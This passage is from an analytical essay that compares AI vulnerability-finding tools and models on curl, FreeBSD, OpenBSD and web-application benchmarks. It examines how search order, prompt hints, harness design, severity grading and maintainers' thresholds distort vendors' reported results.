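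The people running the tools also differed. Stenberg writes that several AISLE engineers spent "a lot of time and energy" on curl over about a year, and he praises the skilled people behind the tool. AISLE's staff must also have learned from a year of the curl team's verdicts what the team accepts as a vulnerability. Mythos's May results came from one outside operator, and nobody has said who ran it in August. Spending is also unclear. AISLE said in June that its system could outperform frontier models "at a fraction of the cost", but it published no cost for its own searches or anyone else's.

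AISLE's system itself had changed. AISLE says that curl began using it in February 2026 and that it received important improvements in late summer. According to curl's table of CVEs, which lists the first version affected by each flaw, the newest of AISLE's six August flaws dates from version 8.14.0, released in May 2025. All six were therefore in the code when AISLE searched it in autumn 2025 and again before the June 2026 release, but AISLE reported none of them until August. The improvements may explain the difference, but so may extra runs, a newer model or a change in where the engineers looked. Whatever the reason, AISLE's August score applies to a particular version of its system, and its earlier searches missed the same six flaws as everyone else's.

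### The effect of going first or last

A tool that searches after others have finished can find only the flaws they left. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and two tools each have an even chance of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The first tool finds about 20, and the maintainers fix them. The second would also have found about 20 of the original 40, but about 10 of those are already fixed, so it finds only about 10, even though it is as good as the first.

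If there are *N* flaws and each tool has a probability *p* of finding each one, the *k*th tool to search gets credit for about *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) flaws. When someone ran Mythos on curl in May, AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had already searched the code. With the same made-up numbers, a fourth identical tool would get credit for 40 × 0.5 × 0.5³ = 2.5 flaws, an eighth as many as the first.

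The effect is stronger when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each tool finds an easy flaw 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The first tool still finds about 20, 18 of them easy. The second then finds about 1.8 of the 2 remaining easy flaws and 1.8 of the 18 remaining hard ones, or 3.6 in all. Stenberg thought the earlier tools had this advantage over Mythos, so its single accepted flaw in May can't show that it was worse.

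In August, the order effect worked against AISLE, because it searched after three other tools had found nothing. It still found more than any of them, so order alone can't explain its lead. Something about AISLE's model, harness, staff, spending or version made it better at finding the flaws that remained.

However, it may have been better only at finding those particular flaws. Two tools might each be able to find 20 of 40 flaws, with 10 in common. If someone runs the first tool until it finds nothing new and then runs the second, the second will find 10 more. The score for that final round is 0 to 10, although both tools can find the same number of flaws. Reversing the order would reverse the score. Mythos had searched curl at least once before August, and ZeroPath several times, so they may already have found all the flaws they could. AISLE had also searched curl before, which makes this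 explanation less convincing, but its system had changed in the meantime.

Later results suggest that the tools find different flaws. OSS Scanner found the HIGH flaw after AISLE's August search, and five more accepted flaws after AISLE's 18 in October. It would be hard to rank the tools from these results, since each has found flaws that the other had not found.

### Acceptance rates

Another way to compare the tools is by the share of their reports that curl accepted as vulnerabilities. This removes the advantage of sending more reports, but the batches are small, so the table gives a 95% Wilson interval for each rate. The interval is roughly the range of underlying acceptance rates that fit the observed result.

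| Batch | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Rate | 95% interval | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 3.6–62.4% | 2 of 5 |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 6 of 29 | 20.7% | 9.8–38.4% | 28 of 29, by AISLE's count |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 | 11.1% | 4.8–23.5% | 41 of 45 |

For *k* accepted reports out of *n*, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

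(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The simpler textbook formula is unreliable with so few reports. For one accepted report out of five, it gives a range from −15% to 55%.

All three intervals overlap. This does not prove that the rates are equal, but a direct comparison of the two larger batches is also inconclusive. AISLE's rate is 9.6 percentage points higher than OSS Scanner's, a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula treats every report as independent, but reports from one tool tend to share mistakes.

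AISLE's figure of 6 out of 29 also dates from when the team had reviewed only some of the reports, and some of the six may not be among the 29. Curl has not published its own breakdown.

The last column of the table shows how much a rate depends on what counts as a success. Of OSS Scanner's reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a real vulnerability. In October 2025, only about 15% of the 809 issues from ZeroPath and AISLE led to a confirmed problem that curl fixed. The tools probably improved a good deal over the following year, but their operators may also have filtered the later batches more strictly before sending them. An operator can raise a tool's acceptance rate by holding back doubtful findings, even if some of them are real.

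### Eighteen CVEs or one serious flaw?

Counting CVEs puts AISLE far ahead of Anthropic in the October release, by 18 to one, but Anthropic's was the only flaw graded HIGH.

There is no agreed way to convert one measure into the other. Suppose for simplicity that all of AISLE's 18 flaws were LOW. AISLE would win by 18 points to 10 if one HIGH flaw were worth ten LOW ones, but Anthropic would win by 20 to 18 if it were worth 20. Curl's maintainers do not publish such a weight. They did bring the release forward because of the HIGH report, and Stenberg described the other flaws then pending as less serious. But he also thought a successful attack very unlikely, so the HIGH grade may overstate the danger to an ordinary user.

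Severity also depends on who assigns it. Joshua Rogers at AISLE found a memory error, CVE-2026-10536, that curl published in June. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, records curl's own grade as LOW in *CURL CVE 2026 10536*. Its entry for the Ubuntu operating system, *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-10536* (2026), gives the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "Critical", on the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but also lists Ubuntu's own rating of low.

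The CVSS score is based on an attack over the network that is easy to carry out and needs no action by the user. In practice, the flaw is triggered only if an application sets up an uncommon HTTP/2 feature, resets the transfer and then cleans it up, which few programs do. The curl project does not use CVSS because it considers the system broken. This flaw would rank as nearly the worst possible in a league table based on CVSS scores, but would fall in the lowest category in one based on curl's grades.

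### Curl's changing threshold

Most of these counts depend on where the maintainers draw the line between an ordinary bug and a LOW vulnerability, which is a matter of judgement. They have long had an informal category, "lower than LOW", for flaws that could cause harm in theory but need such unlikely conditions that a CVE would do more harm than good, because every curl CVE makes security teams around the world check and update their software. Stenberg's posts in daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives* describe a case from December 2025 in which curl could wrongly accept a website's certificate, but only if the site's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The maintainers fixed the bug but refused a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and MITRE upheld the refusal in June 2026.

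In October, with many reports still arriving, Stenberg wrote that he intended to reject more of them. The team had discussed dismissing all LOW flaws, but decided it couldn't, because if curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation may issue one. The team chose to raise the threshold instead. By November, according to Stenberg, it was classing more of the far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs than before.

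This makes OSS Scanner's five accepted reports hard to compare with AISLE's earlier counts. If the older threshold had let through five of the 36 reports that curl classed as ordinary bugs, the scanner's total would have doubled to ten. AISLE's 18 October CVEs all went out before the policy change of 26 October, so the curl team probably judged most of them by the older, looser standard. Curl's figures do not show how much of the scanner's low acceptance rate came from the higher threshold and how much from its tendency to overstate minor bugs.

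Now that LOW and MEDIUM reports are public, anyone can read one as soon as it is filed and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Stenberg says researchers were already doing this after each release, feeding the newly published CVEs to their models to find similar flaws or gaps in the fixes. A tool's later finds may therefore depend partly on another tool's earlier ones, and the credits would not show it.

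The time that curl was open to reports also varied between releases. The maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give themselves a rest, and reopened on 3 August. The September release covered 70 days, more than a third of them closed to reports. The October release covered 42 days, all open to reports, although the team paused its own work for a few days before the release. The jump from nine curl CVEs to 24 therefore reflects more than a change in how well the tools searched.

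### The same problems in FreeBSD and OpenSSL

AISLE has made similar comparisons, including one on FreeBSD, an open-source operating system that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* (Fort, 2026) reports a three-to-three tie in FreeBSD vulnerabilities, though the score depends on which dates count. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about.)

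| Period | AISLE | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 only | 3 | 2 |
| April 2026 plus the 26 March advisory | 3 | 3 |

FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April, crediting Rogers of AISLE on three and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on two. Fort's summary gives Carlini three of the eight, but the list of credits in the same post shows two. The third is the showcase flaw, which FreeBSD published on 26 March and Fort includes "to be fair". Including it favours Anthropic, so Fort was not picking dates to flatter AISLE. But starting the count a few days earlier turns AISLE's lead into a tie, and ending it on 28 April would leave AISLE with none, because FreeBSD published all three flaws credited to AISLE on 29 April.

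The two April credits to Carlini also read "using Claude" without naming a model, so they may not be Mythos results. FreeBSD's release engineering lead, Colin Percival, said that AI had found six of the eight flaws. AISLE and Carlini account for five, so at least one of the other three finders used AI without the credit showing it. The tally excludes flaws that either company had found but FreeBSD had not yet published. AISLE said it had more than ten of these, and Anthropic may have had some too.

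AISLE has a stronger result on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to Fort, AISLE found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that the project disclosed in three security releases between September 2025 and April 2026. The April release credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of the same five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. The joint credit removes the order effect for that flaw and shows that both companies had searched at least some of the same code. Fort acknowledges that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of OpenSSL the company examined, so its model may have missed the other four flaws or never been run on the code that contained them.

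### The Berkeley rankings

Fort also cites the Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, which tracks public CVEs found by AI agents and ranks the agents' makers in eight categories. AISLE came first in three, and Anthropic and Google in one each. The ranking is more credible than a company's own count because it is independent of AISLE, but it uses the same kind of data.

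AISLE ranks first for the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, the variety of types, and coverage of the types that MITRE considers most dangerous. The last two results depend partly on the first, because a company with more CVEs will usually cover more types even if its tool is no more versatile. Suppose flaws come in 25 equally common types, and two tools find them at random. A tool with 20 CVEs would cover about 14 types on average, and a tool with 200 would cover nearly all 25.

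The CVE data also do not show how many projects a company searched, how much it spent, or how often it found nothing. A company that searches 100 neglected programs may have a higher total than one that spends the same effort on a single well-audited program, even if its tool is worse.

Such tables put general models at a further disadvantage. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the preceding months, all involving AI to some extent. Many came from individual researchers, who are credited under their own names. If 20 people each find one flaw with Claude Code, the credits show 20 people with one flaw each, whereas AISLE's finds are grouped under one company.

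### Curl as a single test case

Curl is also unusual because years of testing and built-in limits on the size of incoming data have removed most of the common memory errors. Curl's table marks only one of AISLE's six August flaws as a mistake typical of the C language, such as a memory error. A tool that relies on crashes to confirm its findings would probably miss the other five. A different tool might do better on a program with many memory errors.

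The lack of HIGH flaws among AISLE's curl results may have more to do with curl than with AISLE. Mythos found far more in Firefox than in curl. On 27 August, the day Fort sent the last of the six curl reports, AISLE announced six high and critical flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program.

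## How much does it matter how the model is pointed at the code?

Too many things vary at once in comparisons of whole systems on live code, like those on curl. In April 2026, three companies ran tests that were closer to controlled experiments. They took code containing flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding, and showed it to models that anyone could use. If those models also found the flaws, finding them did not require Mythos. The companies reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they showed the models different amounts of code and told them different things about it.

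Fort published AISLE's first attempt within two days of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. On 17 April, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported that five models almost always failed when given whole files. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* described successes with an open-source coding agent. Fort's *System Over Model* then introduced nano-analyzer, a small scanner that AISLE ran over two entire operating-system kernels. All three companies sell security tools, and each company's conclusions favour the kind it sells.

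### Two flaws of different difficulty

The FreeBSD flaw is in code that authenticates requests to a file server. One function copies login data from an incoming message into a 128-byte space in memory, where a header already takes up 32 bytes. Other parts of the system allow up to 400 bytes of login data, and the function never checks that the data fits in the remaining 96. This is a buffer overflow, one of the most familiar mistakes in C. A reader who knows that the length comes from the network can see it within a few lines.

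The OpenBSD flaw is in the code for selective acknowledgement, a feature of the internet protocol TCP that lets a receiver report which ranges of data have arrived. Carlini and colleagues call it "quite subtle", because seeing it means putting three facts together:

- The code checks the end of a reported range but not its start.
- One path through the code writes to an empty pointer, which crashes the machine, but ordinary numbers can never lead there.
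- The numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, so the code's comparisons can go wrong for a start value that is far out of range, and this opens the path.

Someone who notices the second fact but misses the third could reasonably decide that the code is safe.

| Test | Code shown | Hint | Tools | Runs | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The flawed function | Where the data comes from (FreeBSD); which macros to examine (OpenBSD) | None | One call to each of 8 models | Found by 8 of 8 | Full chain from 1 of 8 |
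| Semgrep, function | The flawed function | A request to find the vulnerability | None mentioned | 8 for each of 5 models | A mechanism named in about 25 of 40 | All three parts in 4 of 40 |
| Semgrep, file | The whole file | The same request | None mentioned | 8 for each of 5 models | Main finding in 2 of 40 | Main finding in 1 of 40 |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, in chunks | None about the flaw in the published excerpt | Coding agent with access to the repository | 3 for each of 2 models | Opus 4.6 3/3, GPT-5.4 3/3 | Opus 4.6 3/3, GPT-5.4 0/3 |
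| nano-analyzer, file | The whole file | Examples of common memory flaws | Text search | 3 for each of 6 models | 13 of 18 | Not reported |
| nano-analyzer, kernels | Every source file, one at a time | The same examples | Text search | One scan of each kernel | Other bugs found | Candidates only |

### When the model sees only the flawed function

In AISLE's first test, Fort gave each model the FreeBSD function, so the model did not have to search for it. Fort also explained that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the incoming packet. All eight models reported the overflow, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, a free OpenAI model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time.

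The models' results differed much more on the OpenBSD function. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family, explained the whole chain and got an A+ from Fort. Kimi K2, a free Chinese model, got an A- for a partial explanation. The other six models' grades ranged from B+ to F. DeepSeek R1 considered the wraparound but dismissed it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

The prompt for this test asked the models to consider how two named comparison macros behave when sequence numbers wrap around, which is the third fact on the list above and the hardest to spot. Dawid Moczadło of Vidoc pointed out this hint, according to *Dissecting Mythos, The $0 Security Stack, GitHub Action Red Team Framework*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec. In the caveats, Fort mentions hints of this kind and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

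Semgrep showed five models the same OpenBSD function and simply asked them to find the vulnerability, which gives some idea of how much the hint helped. Its run-by-run table marks the three parts of the flaw as b, w and n, presumably for the missing bound, the wraparound and the null pointer. Gemini 3.1 Pro found none of them in any run. The other four models found the missing bound in all 32 of their combined runs and the null pointer in 29, but the wraparound in only four. In one of those four, DeepSeek R1 then concluded that the code was safe.

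The models in Semgrep's test therefore usually missed the part that AISLE's prompt had pointed out. Comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the hint helped, because the companies mostly tested different models, and six of AISLE's eight failed even with the hint. To measure its effect, someone would have to run the same models with and without that one sentence, which none of the four attempts did.

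Semgrep's and AISLE's results on the FreeBSD function are closer than their headlines suggest. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 earned Semgrep's second-highest mark in all eight runs, for describing the role of the code's rounding of lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the function every time without naming a mechanism, but flagging it proves little when the model is given only one function. No run got the top mark, which required stating the 400-byte limit or the resulting 304-byte overflow. The limit is set elsewhere in the code, so a model that sees only the function can hardly work it out. Fort's results table gives an overflow size for only two of AISLE's eight models, so several of AISLE's successes might also have missed Semgrep's top mark.

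### When the model has to find the function

When Semgrep gave the models the whole file, their results fell sharply. For FreeBSD, the models named the right function as their main finding in two of 40 runs, both by GPT-5.4, and in another eight only as a secondary or corrected finding. For OpenBSD, they named the right function as their main finding in one run and mentioned it in ten others.

The models also failed on different files. Opus 4.6 eventually reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs but never mentioned the OpenBSD one. Qwen 3.6 Plus named the OpenBSD function in all eight runs but the FreeBSD one in only one. Eight runs are enough to show that the difference was more than luck, but not to explain it. Semgrep concludes that relying on a single model is risky.

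Vidoc Security also started from files that people had chosen, but it used opencode, an open-source coding agent, to examine each file in chunks. The model under test read the file and planned how to divide it. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could open any other file in the repository. In the published FreeBSD example, the model divided the file into 42 chunks, and the flawed function was in chunk 30. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found this flaw in all three runs. On OpenBSD, Opus succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

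GPT-5.4 allows the most direct comparison, because three of the tests gave it the same FreeBSD file. It found the flaw in two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain request, three of three with Vidoc's chunks, and three of three inside nano-analyzer. If the set-up made no difference, the eight successes among the 14 runs would include all six Vidoc and nano-analyzer runs only about 1% of the time. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern on the OpenBSD file, succeeding in none of eight runs for Semgrep and three of three for Vidoc.

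The companies scored the answers differently and may have used different model settings, so the 1% understates the uncertainty. But the gap is large and has a plausible explanation. A model that has to find "the vulnerability" in 1,653 lines can settle on the first suspicious code it finds. With 42 separate assignments, each function has an agent that must look at it. Cloudflare similarly found that narrow questions worked better than broad ones in its own harness.

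Dividing the file did not help GPT-5.4 with the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc recorded no reproduction in three runs, although in Semgrep's test GPT-5.4 had usually identified two of the flaw's three parts when shown the function alone. The instructions may explain this. In its published prompts, Vidoc asked for only real, concrete vulnerabilities backed by evidence, so a model that missed the wraparound could reasonably leave out a crash that seemed impossible to trigger. With only three runs, the result could also be due to chance.

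Vidoc tested the models on three other programs from Anthropic's announcement. Both models found a certificate flaw in the encryption library Botan in every run, but neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another encryption library. In the best wolfSSL run, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood the check's purpose. Vidoc does not say how many false alarms the agents working on other chunks raised.

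### Who should narrow the search?

Fort defends the first test by arguing that a good harness would give the model the same kind of snippet. AISLE's and Anthropic's systems both narrow the code before a model examines it closely, so Fort thinks the test isolates a later stage of a process whose earlier stages already exist. Vidoc's result partly supports this, because an agent reached the FreeBSD function by following the model's own plan, and nobody at Vidoc chose the line numbers.

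But people had still chosen the file, and that narrowed the search far more than choosing a chunk within it. FreeBSD's kernel directory has about 7.5 million lines, roughly 4,500 times as many as the 1,653 in the chosen file. The file is only about 28 times as long as the 58-line chunk that Vidoc's agent examined. Vidoc says that scanning a single file cost less than $30. Scanning all of the directory's roughly 35,000 files could therefore cost up to about $1 million, so anyone using this method on a whole kernel would need a way to decide which files to scan.

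Critics argued that AISLE had made this decision with hindsight. On Hacker News, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek compared the test to Heartbleed, a famous flaw in OpenSSL. He wrote that any C programmer shown only the vulnerable lines would spot the mistake, but it took a skilled researcher to discover it inside a large program. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder recalls that many vendors rushed to show that their tools could find Heartbleed once everyone knew about it, and adds that such a result means little without a false-positive rate.

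Clint Gibler, who writes tl;dr sec, called AISLE's first post "highly misleading" as an experiment. Gibler objected that the models did not have to search, that the prompts fitted the particular flaws, and that Fort discussed neither false positives nor the cost of scanning a whole codebase. The researcher Sean Heelan had already raised the underlying concern in 2025, in a warning against choosing functions arbitrarily to show a model, which noperator quotes in *slice*.

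Several people on Hacker News replied that the search is trivial to automate, because a short program can feed every function to a cheap model in turn. This is true, but it changes what the model has to be good at. If a share *π* of all functions is flawed, and a model flags a share *s* of the flawed functions and a share *f* of the sound ones, then

precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

If ten of 100,000 functions are flawed and the model flags all ten along with 5% of the rest, it produces about 5,000 false alarms and its precision is 0.2%. When a person hands over the flawed function, *π* is 1 and *f* drops out of the formula. Precision is then 100%, even for a model that calls all code vulnerable. AISLE's first test therefore could not show whether a model would be useful in a loop. Most of the models it tested still reported the FreeBSD flaw after Fort supplied a corrected version.

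Semgrep's advice has a similar gap. It recommends using ordinary static analysis to pick out suspicious places for a model to examine, because the models it tested did better with single functions than with whole files. But people who knew where the flaws were had picked those functions, and Semgrep did not show that a static analyser would have picked the same ones.

### Scanning the whole kernel

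AISLE responded to this criticism with nano-analyzer. Fort describes it as a deliberately simple program of about 1,700 lines that examines every file instead of choosing where to look. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. A second call looks for flaws. The model then reviews each reported flaw over several rounds, searching the repository's text for evidence, and makes a final decision. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

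Fort first tested the scanner on the FreeBSD file alone. Across six models, it found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4 found it every time, while Qwen3-32B found it in only one of three runs. The models had to pick the flaw out of the whole file, so this is much better evidence than the earlier test. However, in a comment that tl;dr sec quotes, Heelan objected that the scanner's prompt included an example of the same kind of mistake, in which a program copies data into a fixed-size space. The example would help with many ordinary overflows, so it's a weaker hint than the one for OpenBSD, but it still favours this target.

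AISLE then scanned FreeBSD's whole kernel directory with GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's range. The scan took ten hours. All the work, including an OpenBSD scan and the tests on single files, cost under $100 in API fees. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants.

Fort says "a number" of these were real. Two were in the same part of FreeBSD as the Mythos flaw, and the maintainer, Rick Macklem, confirmed one of them, a missing fix from 2017. AISLE also reported a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. These bugs matter more than finding the known flaw again, because nobody had told the scanner or its operators where to look.

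A Hacker News commenter had predicted that a small model scanning FreeBSD would report the Mythos flaw among so many false alarms that finding it wouldn't matter. Fort's post does not settle this. Hundreds of findings is not many for 35,000 files, but AISLE examined only 30 to 40 of them, and Fort does not say how many of those were false alarms. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* provides some evidence. A later scan of about fifty FreeBSD files with a different small model left 30 findings, and only one was a real defect.

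Fort also does not report finding the Mythos flaw in the kernel-wide scan. He argues that the scanner treats each file separately, so it would do as well on the flawed file in a full scan as it did in the test. That is right about detection, but someone must then notice the finding among hundreds of others. If 300 findings survived, reviewers read 35 of them, and the ranking was no better than random, a flaw that the scanner detects two-thirds of the time, as GPT-5.4-nano did, would reach a reviewer in only about 8% of scans. A good ranking would raise that a lot, but Fort does not say where the Mythos flaw would have ranked.

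The OpenBSD scan had produced bug candidates but no confirmed results when the post was published, and Fort does not claim that it found the Mythos flaw. According to the scanner's documentation, AISLE's *Nano-analyzer*, it can miss entire classes of flaw, including logic errors, and will probably miss flaws that depend on several files. AISLE also tested the scanner on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that its main system had found in 2025, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort's detailed example is the one it detected most reliably. A simple loop with a cheap model evidently performs much worse than AISLE's own product.

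### Knowing the answer in advance

Everyone who ran these tests already knew the answers. FreeBSD had published its advisory on 26 March, as Fort notes elsewhere, and Anthropic had explained both flaws in detail on 7 April. This knowledge could have affected which file the testers chose, how they worded the prompt, which examples they put in it and how they marked a vague answer. Tests run with this knowledge also don't show what a search would cost. Carlini and colleagues say the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which of about a thousand runs would succeed. The whole search cost up to 400 times as much. The tests that started from the right file or function repeated only the equivalent of the successful run.

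The models themselves were less likely to have access to the answers. OpenAI released both GPT-OSS models in August 2025, months before either flaw became public, and a model without tools cannot look anything up. An agent with internet access could, but Vidoc does not say whether its agents had that access.

The choice of target also favours Mythos Preview, because Anthropic selected both flaws from those the model had found. None of the four attempts tested it under the same conditions as the other models, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it would find the OpenBSD flaw in eight tries at the right file. Opus 4.6 failed all eight tries in Semgrep's test, but that is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 31%. If Mythos Preview's rate were 20%, Semgrep's eight runs would be too few to distinguish the two models.

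AISLE's 26-year-old FreeBSD bug has the opposite bias, because AISLE chose it from nano-analyzer's successes. Nano-analyzer detected the bug in 17 of 19 later runs with six models, but nobody has published a Mythos run on that file. Both of Anthropic's examples also fit within a single function, so they provide little evidence about flaws that a reader can see only by following data through several files.

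People also narrowed Anthropic's original search. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post hostile to Anthropic's claims, reports that Carlini confirmed by email that Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw. Carlini had written the scaffold and set up a FreeBSD environment. So a person chose the operating system but, as far as Anthropic's account shows, not the function or the type of mistake.

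These tests used an older generation of models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, refers to Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as successors to Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models have since been released. Epoch found it unclear how much Mythos Preview had improved the discovery of flaws on a fixed budget, because spending on the search had risen at the same time. Repeating the April tests with current models would not resolve this, because their training data may include descriptions of both flaws.

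## What changes when the model stays the same and the harness differs?

The April tests on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws changed the prompt, the amount of code shown and the scoring together. A cleaner test changes only the harness and keeps the model and the programs the same. Several companies and research groups published such tests in 2026. In some, a model found three or four times as much with a security harness. In others, the choice of harness made little difference, and in one the security-specific version did worse than a plain request.

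### Semgrep's benchmark of missing access checks

Semgrep has tested many models on one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A web application with an IDOR takes an identifier from a request, such as an account number, without checking that the user is allowed to see that account, so anyone can get another person's data by changing the number. These flaws are hard to find by searching for dangerous code because the mistake is a missing check.

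Semgrep's own product, Semgrep Multimodal, first lists an application's endpoints (the addresses at which it accepts requests) and then points the model at them. The other models got the code and a prompt with some advice on IDORs, but had to find the endpoints themselves. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published in June, compares the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

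F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

GPT-5.5 scored 61% inside Semgrep's harness and 20% outside it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% inside it and 28% in Claude Code. Semgrep warns that this was "one task, one dataset, one run". According to its table, the author only assumed that the lower GPT-5.5 score came from Codex.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* followed on 25 August. It uses 275 human-reviewed places in four codebases, 144 of which are real IDORs. Semgrep ranks 17 "raw" configurations and keeps its own harness in a separate group. Mythos came fifth on precision, at 80.0%, but 15th on recall, with 20 of the 144 flaws found (13.9%). Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall of the raw configurations, at 38.2%.

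Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, so this was not really a test of the raw model. Semgrep points out that the product looks for many kinds of flaw, whereas the other models had a prompt only about IDORs. The scoring also differed, with a language model judging Mythos's findings and fixed matching rules scoring the others'. Semgrep had no cost figure for the Mythos scan.

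The recall figures may also be based on different totals. GLM 5.2, a free Chinese model, ranks above Mythos with 16.0% recall. Its run cost $4.29, or $0.23 per correct finding, which implies about 19 correct findings. Its precision of 82.6% also fits 19 correct out of 23. But 19 is 16.0% of 119, and only 13.2% of 144. Opus 4.8's figures also fit a total of 119, with 17 correct. If all the models were tested on the same 144 flaws, Mythos found slightly more than either of these two models, even though Semgrep ranks both above it. Semgrep does not explain the smaller total, so Mythos's 15th place is shaky even for IDORs.

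GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. It was 24.7% with the standard prompt. The highest recall was probably the 72.2% that Semgrep reports for its own harness, which would put the lowest at about 11%. Two days later, Semgrep (2026) reported 11.3% for Codex Security, so that was probably the third harness. If so, Semgrep's harness roughly tripled the model's recall compared with the standard prompt, and Codex Security more than halved it.

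Semgrep concludes that the harness has a larger effect than the model. On these figures, the two effects are close in relative terms, because raw recall also varied 5.7-fold between models, from 6.7% to 38.2%.

Semgrep's harness found more flaws than Mythos but also raised more false alarms. The later post reports its recall as 59.9%, not 72.2%, and its precision as 57.5%. With 144 real flaws, that is about 86 correct findings and 64 wrong ones, compared with 20 and 5 for Mythos. Reviewers confirmed 63 IDORs that Semgrep's harness found and Mythos missed. Most of this lead was not luck, since the harness found 40 of the 63 in all three of its runs.

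The scores are unstable in other ways. GLM 5.2's F1 fell from 39% in June to 26.8% in August. Kimi K3, another free model, had a recall of 24.4% through one hosting company and 21.8% through another. In its July post on the GPT-5.6 models, Semgrep says its benchmarks rest on ten runs, which is inconsistent with the single run in June. Differences of a few points in these tables mean little, but the difference between a score of 25% and one of 60% or 70% is too large to dismiss.

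It is less clear how much of that gap would carry over to other code. Listing every endpoint is an unusually good strategy for IDORs, because each endpoint either has the right check or lacks it. Semgrep says it built the benchmark to learn where its harness did poorly, and fixing a harness against the same four codebases can raise its score there more than elsewhere. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* reports that on the hardest of the four, the harness found only about 22% of 27 flaws with Opus 4.6, while other set-ups found 15% to 22%.

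### Escape's weak baseline

Escape sells automated penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). Its *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* compares the company's product, Cascade, with Claude Opus 4.8 run without a harness. On two real open-source applications, with the source code available, Opus found 15 flaws and Cascade found 56. Escape attributes the whole difference to the harness.

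Both the model and the harness vary in this comparison. Escape says the harness is the only variable, but it also says Cascade sends each step to whichever of several models handles it best. Escape's staff validated the findings on both sides, and nobody knows how many flaws the two applications contain.

The bigger problem is that the baseline is weak. Escape ran Opus for about an hour per application, with no orchestration and no memory shared across the target. A company without Cascade would probably do more, such as use a general coding agent, run the model on each file in turn, or repeat the run. A weak baseline is a confound because the gap attributed to the specialised product then includes everything that any competent set-up would add.

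A much smaller harness can close a good part of such a gap. Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* describes how one tester tried Claude on the small web application the firm uses to test job applicants. Neither a one-line request nor Claude Code's security-review command found enough flaws to pass. The tester then wrote a simple script that went through the files one by one and required a repeatable demonstration of each flaw. With Opus 4.7, the script passed in 51 minutes and cost $29. A commercial harness would have had far less room to improve on that script than on the earlier attempts. This is a single anecdote, but it fits Cloudflare's complaint about single sessions.

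Escape's data also fit its explanation poorly. Escape argues that a bare model keeps up only where it has seen the answers, but Opus alone came closest to Cascade on Duck Store, a test application Escape built so that no model could have memorised its flaws. Opus found 17 flaws there and Cascade found 20. Escape attributes this near-tie to public answers, which contradicts its reason for building the application. Thousands of web pages describe the flaws in Juice Shop, a training application, yet Opus found 24 there and Cascade found 49.

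Security harnesses vary widely in how much they find. The consultancy Doyensec had earlier tested two other commercial products on Photoview, one of the two real applications, and counted 32 findings for Aikido's and 7 for XBOW's. Opus alone found 8 in Escape's test, but Escape and Doyensec tested under different conditions.

### The fourfold spread from UC Santa Barbara

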